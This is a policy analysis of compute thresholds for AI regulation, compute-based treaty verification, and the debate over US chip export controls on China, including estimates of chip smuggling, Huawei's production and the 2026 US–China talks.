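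Counting everything a company spends on compute avoids the question of how efficient a single training run is. Lawmakers have already moved in this direction with the spending and revenue tests in the FRONTIER Act. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic made compute allocation one of three public measures and called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But a regulator can't tell from a company's total which model to test. The total also includes spending on serving customers, so a company with a popular but unremarkable product could look more dangerous than a small laboratory with a better algorithm.

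Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for plans like Dean and Larsen's, which limit only the compute used to make models more capable. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much than too little. They stop short of the simplest definition, which would include everything an AI company does, because they want to leave room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models. Their approach suits limits on large companies that already keep detailed records, but it would be a poor way to find companies that nobody is monitoring.

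Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, and Kaplan prefers them to a limit on any single input. They would have flagged the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but they can't give any warning before training. Ho and colleagues also found that tests stop being useful over time, so a law that named particular tests could become outdated even faster than one that set a threshold in operations.

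A sensible rule would probably combine these. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to make sure the most capable models are covered, and with the number of users, to cover the most widely used. A low compute threshold could trigger a light duty, such as notifying the regulator, while company size or test results could trigger more demanding ones. This would keep the advance warning without relying on compute alone to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

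### The dispute over treaty verification

backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances. Its reasoning was that nobody could misuse them, because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to matter. If frontier models need less compute than everyone assumed, smaller clusters matter sooner. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's authors had modelled, so a pause could not last as long.

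Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26, and a stronger successor would take more. Both assumptions are guesses, but a run of 10^26 operations keeps 30,000 H100s busy for over three months, which a government would find hard to hide from inspectors and satellites.

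After two years of sixfold annual progress, about 830 chips could do the work of those 30,000, and they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The disclosure is therefore a much bigger problem for a pause meant to last decades than for one meant to last a year or two. It also favours MIRI's draft over Plan A on one point, because MIRI's draft would ban the research that makes hidden clusters more useful, while Plan A would publish it.

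Progress might not continue at that rate under a treaty. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need large numbers of chips to find out which new algorithms work. If that is right, a treaty that took those chips away would also slow algorithmic progress, and its caps would stay effective for longer than the current rate implies. If AI systems could find the same improvements with small experiments, inspectors could rely on counting chips for a much shorter time.

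## Does withholding chips from China make AI safer?

A treaty that limits AI training would need China's cooperation, and since 2022 the United States has refused to sell China its best chips. People who fear an AI disaster disagree about whether this refusal lowers or raises the risk. They often agree about the danger and even about the need for a treaty, but not about whether export controls make a treaty more likely.

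### Two arguments from the same fear

The case for controls has four steps:

1. A developer with rivals close behind can't afford to stop and study a worrying model.
2. Strong models need many advanced chips, and China can't make enough of them. Refusing to sell it chips therefore widens the American lead.
3. American developers can spend part of that lead on caution without being overtaken.
4. A government that is losing a race has more reason to accept a limit on both sides, and the United States could offer chips as part of the deal.

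Amodei shares much of this view, since he wants the controls to stay while the two governments negotiate. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* also argues that the controls reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Its author hopes they will also hinder mass surveillance by authoritarian governments.

Opponents start from how China is likely to respond:

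1. China's leaders see the controls as hostile and become more determined to win the race.
2. They build a separate chip industry, which American location checks and export licences don't reach.
3. As the two economies separate, each government has less to lose by racing.
4. An agreement works only if each side expects the other to keep it, and years of controls have damaged that trust.

alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for easing the controls whether superintelligence is near or far off. If it is near, an American lead is worth less than it seems, because nobody can be confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would be good for humanity. The argument for the distant case begins with the taboo on one country attacking another. Countries usually reserve severe embargoes for states that break such rules, so using one against an ordinary rival makes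 the punishment mean less. alesziegler admits that this is abstract and has less confidence in it.

Supporters reply that countries give up weapons as part of an arms treaty, not before it. They add that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage to the United States, and that lifting them wouldn't undo it. Opponents answer that Washington has plenty of other leverage over China, but that there is very little trust between the two countries and even a partial reversal would restore some. They would have offered China an agreement first and restricted chips only if it refused.

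### How much time a lead in chips buys

The third step of the case for controls depends on the size of the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. By his figures, the United States has about ten times China's compute, and safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. Chip policy matters far more in his account, since it could move the American advantage anywhere between 1.7 times and 30 times. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises these figures and accepts most of them, but not his conclusion.

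Each of those ratios corresponds to a delay. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a country with *R* times less compute reaches the same ability ln *R* ÷ ln 6 years later. The table also shows the delay if the compute needed falls threefold a year. The calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and use their chips in the same way.

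| American advantage in compute | Delay at sixfold yearly progress | Delay at threefold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 25 months |
| 30 times | 23 months | 37 months |

By this measure, a 2% rise in training costs would use up about four days of the lead, which supports Alexander's point about ordinary safety rules. A real slowdown would use up much more. Amodei has in mind one or two extra years for safety research, and a tenfold advantage would provide little more than one year.

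The real lead is probably shorter than the table suggests, because American compute is divided among competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, and Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models. Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at about six months in 2025.

A lead also makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to proceed more cautiously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument for staying ahead doesn't specify how large a lead would allow the United States to slow down.

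How much a lead matters also depends on whose values would shape the result. One commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* doubts that "winning" would be as decisive as people imagine, because the winner might not be able to take over the world quickly. MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence whichever country builds it. On either view, an American lead is less beneficial, though MIRI can still value chip controls as a way to slow one of the competitors.

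### Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025

Export controls gain less time if chips are smuggled into China. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose median estimate is 466,000 chips. Many were newer models, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s.

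Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, drawn from a database of indictments and news investigations. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power: an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the figure. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

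That last adjustment causes most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 diverted H100 equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

Epoch AI's other estimate was based on the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median was 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the supply-side method.

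| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% range) | H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to the whole of 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that figure to 2025, and Epoch AI took parts of its black-market model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could affect all three.

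Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories, so on that estimate smuggling increased its total by about 55%. With sixfold yearly progress, this shortens an American lead by about three months. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates, the lead shrinks by about six weeks to nearly six months.

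Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. Opponents can fairly object that the controls still cause all of their diplomatic damage while delaying China less than intended. Supporters conclude that the government should enforce them better, for instance by tracking chips.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Even with smuggled chips, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which would mean China had about 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Five American companies held 71%, nearly eight times as much.

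Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared two individual sites for Epoch AI: SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger, which is one of the largest data centres in China. They worked out Horinger's size from the outside:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, which showed how much heat the buildings could remove and so how much power the computers inside could use.
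2. They looked for signs that the buildings were working, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades.
3. They assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened.

Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

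Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing one pair of sites doesn't establish the gap between the two countries. China might spread its chips among more and smaller data centres, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one between the two sites. But their figures cover data centres of every kind, and a gigawatt of Huawei's chips provides less computing power than a gigawatt of Nvidia's. The controls restrict the right input, because China is much shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity.

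The Horinger estimate is also relevant to the fear that China will build chips nobody else can monitor. Outsiders found the site, dated its buildings and estimated how many chips it holds without China's help. The top of their range is almost four times the bottom, which is precise enough to tell whether China is close to catching up but far too imprecise to enforce MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s.

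### Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia

On 1 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that it was already serving substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the system produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream of text. DeepSeek also published the software, which makes it easier for other companies to move to Huawei's chips.

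This shows that Huawei can replace Nvidia for running a commercial model. It doesn't show that DeepSeek trains its models on Huawei's chips, and the published software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

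DeepSeek reportedly plans a much larger commitment, a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Each chip is roughly half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now. Shan and Patel (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They note that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, while Huawei needs a leading AI developer to prove that its chips work.

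Huawei's output of AI chips is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which American rules also restrict. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

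The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result by a different method. It makes very generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still finds that Huawei's output, as a share of Nvidia's, falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

China is building the separate chip industry that opponents predicted, but too slowly to close the gap this decade. The forecast is less certain after 2030, because China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines by then and Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically. China's ability to replace foreign chips with its own is therefore a serious concern for someone who expects superintelligence in the late 2030s, but much less so for someone who expects it within a few years.

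It is harder to say whether the controls led China to replace American chips with its own. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. Supporters of the controls infer that China wants self-sufficiency whatever the United States does. Opponents can answer that China would have had less reason to want it if its supplier had been reliable, and that it learned in 2022 how quickly the supply could stop. Either way, lifting the controls now would probably not end China's effort to make its own chips.

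### Copying and renting

A Chinese developer can get around a shortage of chips by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation requires accounts with an American company but not American chips, so export controls on chips don't address it directly. The developer still needs compute to train the copy and serve it to customers.

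Distillation shortens the American lead, which weakens the case for controls, but it also makes followers dependent on the leader. If American companies slowed down, a Chinese company that relied on their models would have less to copy and might slow down too. The American companies could then be more cautious than they could in a simple race. This wouldn't hold for a Chinese developer with strong research of its own.

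Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, at least until the November rule takes full effect. In its account of the chip bills in Congress, Reuters reported that they were trying to secure such capacity before Washington tightened access. The estimates of smuggling and of China's own compute don't include these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies don't publish the total and, as far as its author knows, don't tell the US government either.

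The largest gap in the evidence is how much compute Chinese developers rent. If they rent a great deal, the American advantage is smaller than the figures above suggest, and the November rule could widen that advantage quickly. If they rent little, the rule will add friction with China for a small gain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like identity checks on cloud customers just to learn whether its existing policies work.

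### The talks of September and November 2026

Export controls did not prevent all cooperation on AI between the United States and China in 2026. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the two governments discussed AI in May without signing an agreement. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that the summit produced nothing binding and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

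The November meeting is a better test because the Commerce Department announced its latest chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on safety. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military commitment would work.

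These talks show that China will discuss AI safety and make general promises about it within days of new controls, but not that it would accept inspectors or a limit on training while the controls remain. An incident channel requires little trust and requires each side to give up almost nothing, whereas a treaty like MIRI's would open the most secret data centres in both countries to inspectors. The governments might also have agreed on more if Washington had not tightened the rules that week.

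The evidence for leverage is equally mixed. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks China badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day". Her view supports the case for leverage. But China has leverage too. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

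Nobody has reported an American offer to ease the controls in return for limits on AI. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, he asked for a quarter of the revenue. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are of doubtful value in negotiations and won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. The 2026 talks can't show whether the controls would work as a bargaining tool for safety, because the United States has not used them as one.

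### What would change minds

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* now includes a note conceding that export controls probably would matter, even if policies to boost chip production did not. Its author added the note after a discussion with Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the CNAS estimate.

Supporters of the controls should lose confidence if any of these things happens:

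- Chinese models stay within a few months of the best American ones while China's share of world compute, including rented chips, keeps falling. The controls would then be buying little time.
- Huawei's output rises well above 11% of Nvidia's by 2028, which would mean that substitution is going much faster than Epoch AI expects.
- American companies widen their lead and spend none of it on caution.
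- China offers to accept inspections in return for chips, and the United States refuses.

Opponents should reconsider if they see the following:

- China accepts a verified limit on training, or makes a costly concession towards one, while the controls are still in force.
- The United States eases the controls for several years, and China builds its own chips just as fast and cooperates no more than before. Its weak demand for the H200 is a little evidence of this already.
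- American developers slow down and explain that their lead made it possible.

Some of this evidence could come soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An exchange of chips for a verifiable commitment on AI would be the first direct test of the bargaining argument. If they trade chips for soybeans or minerals instead, the United States will have used the leverage it gained from the controls for something other than safety.
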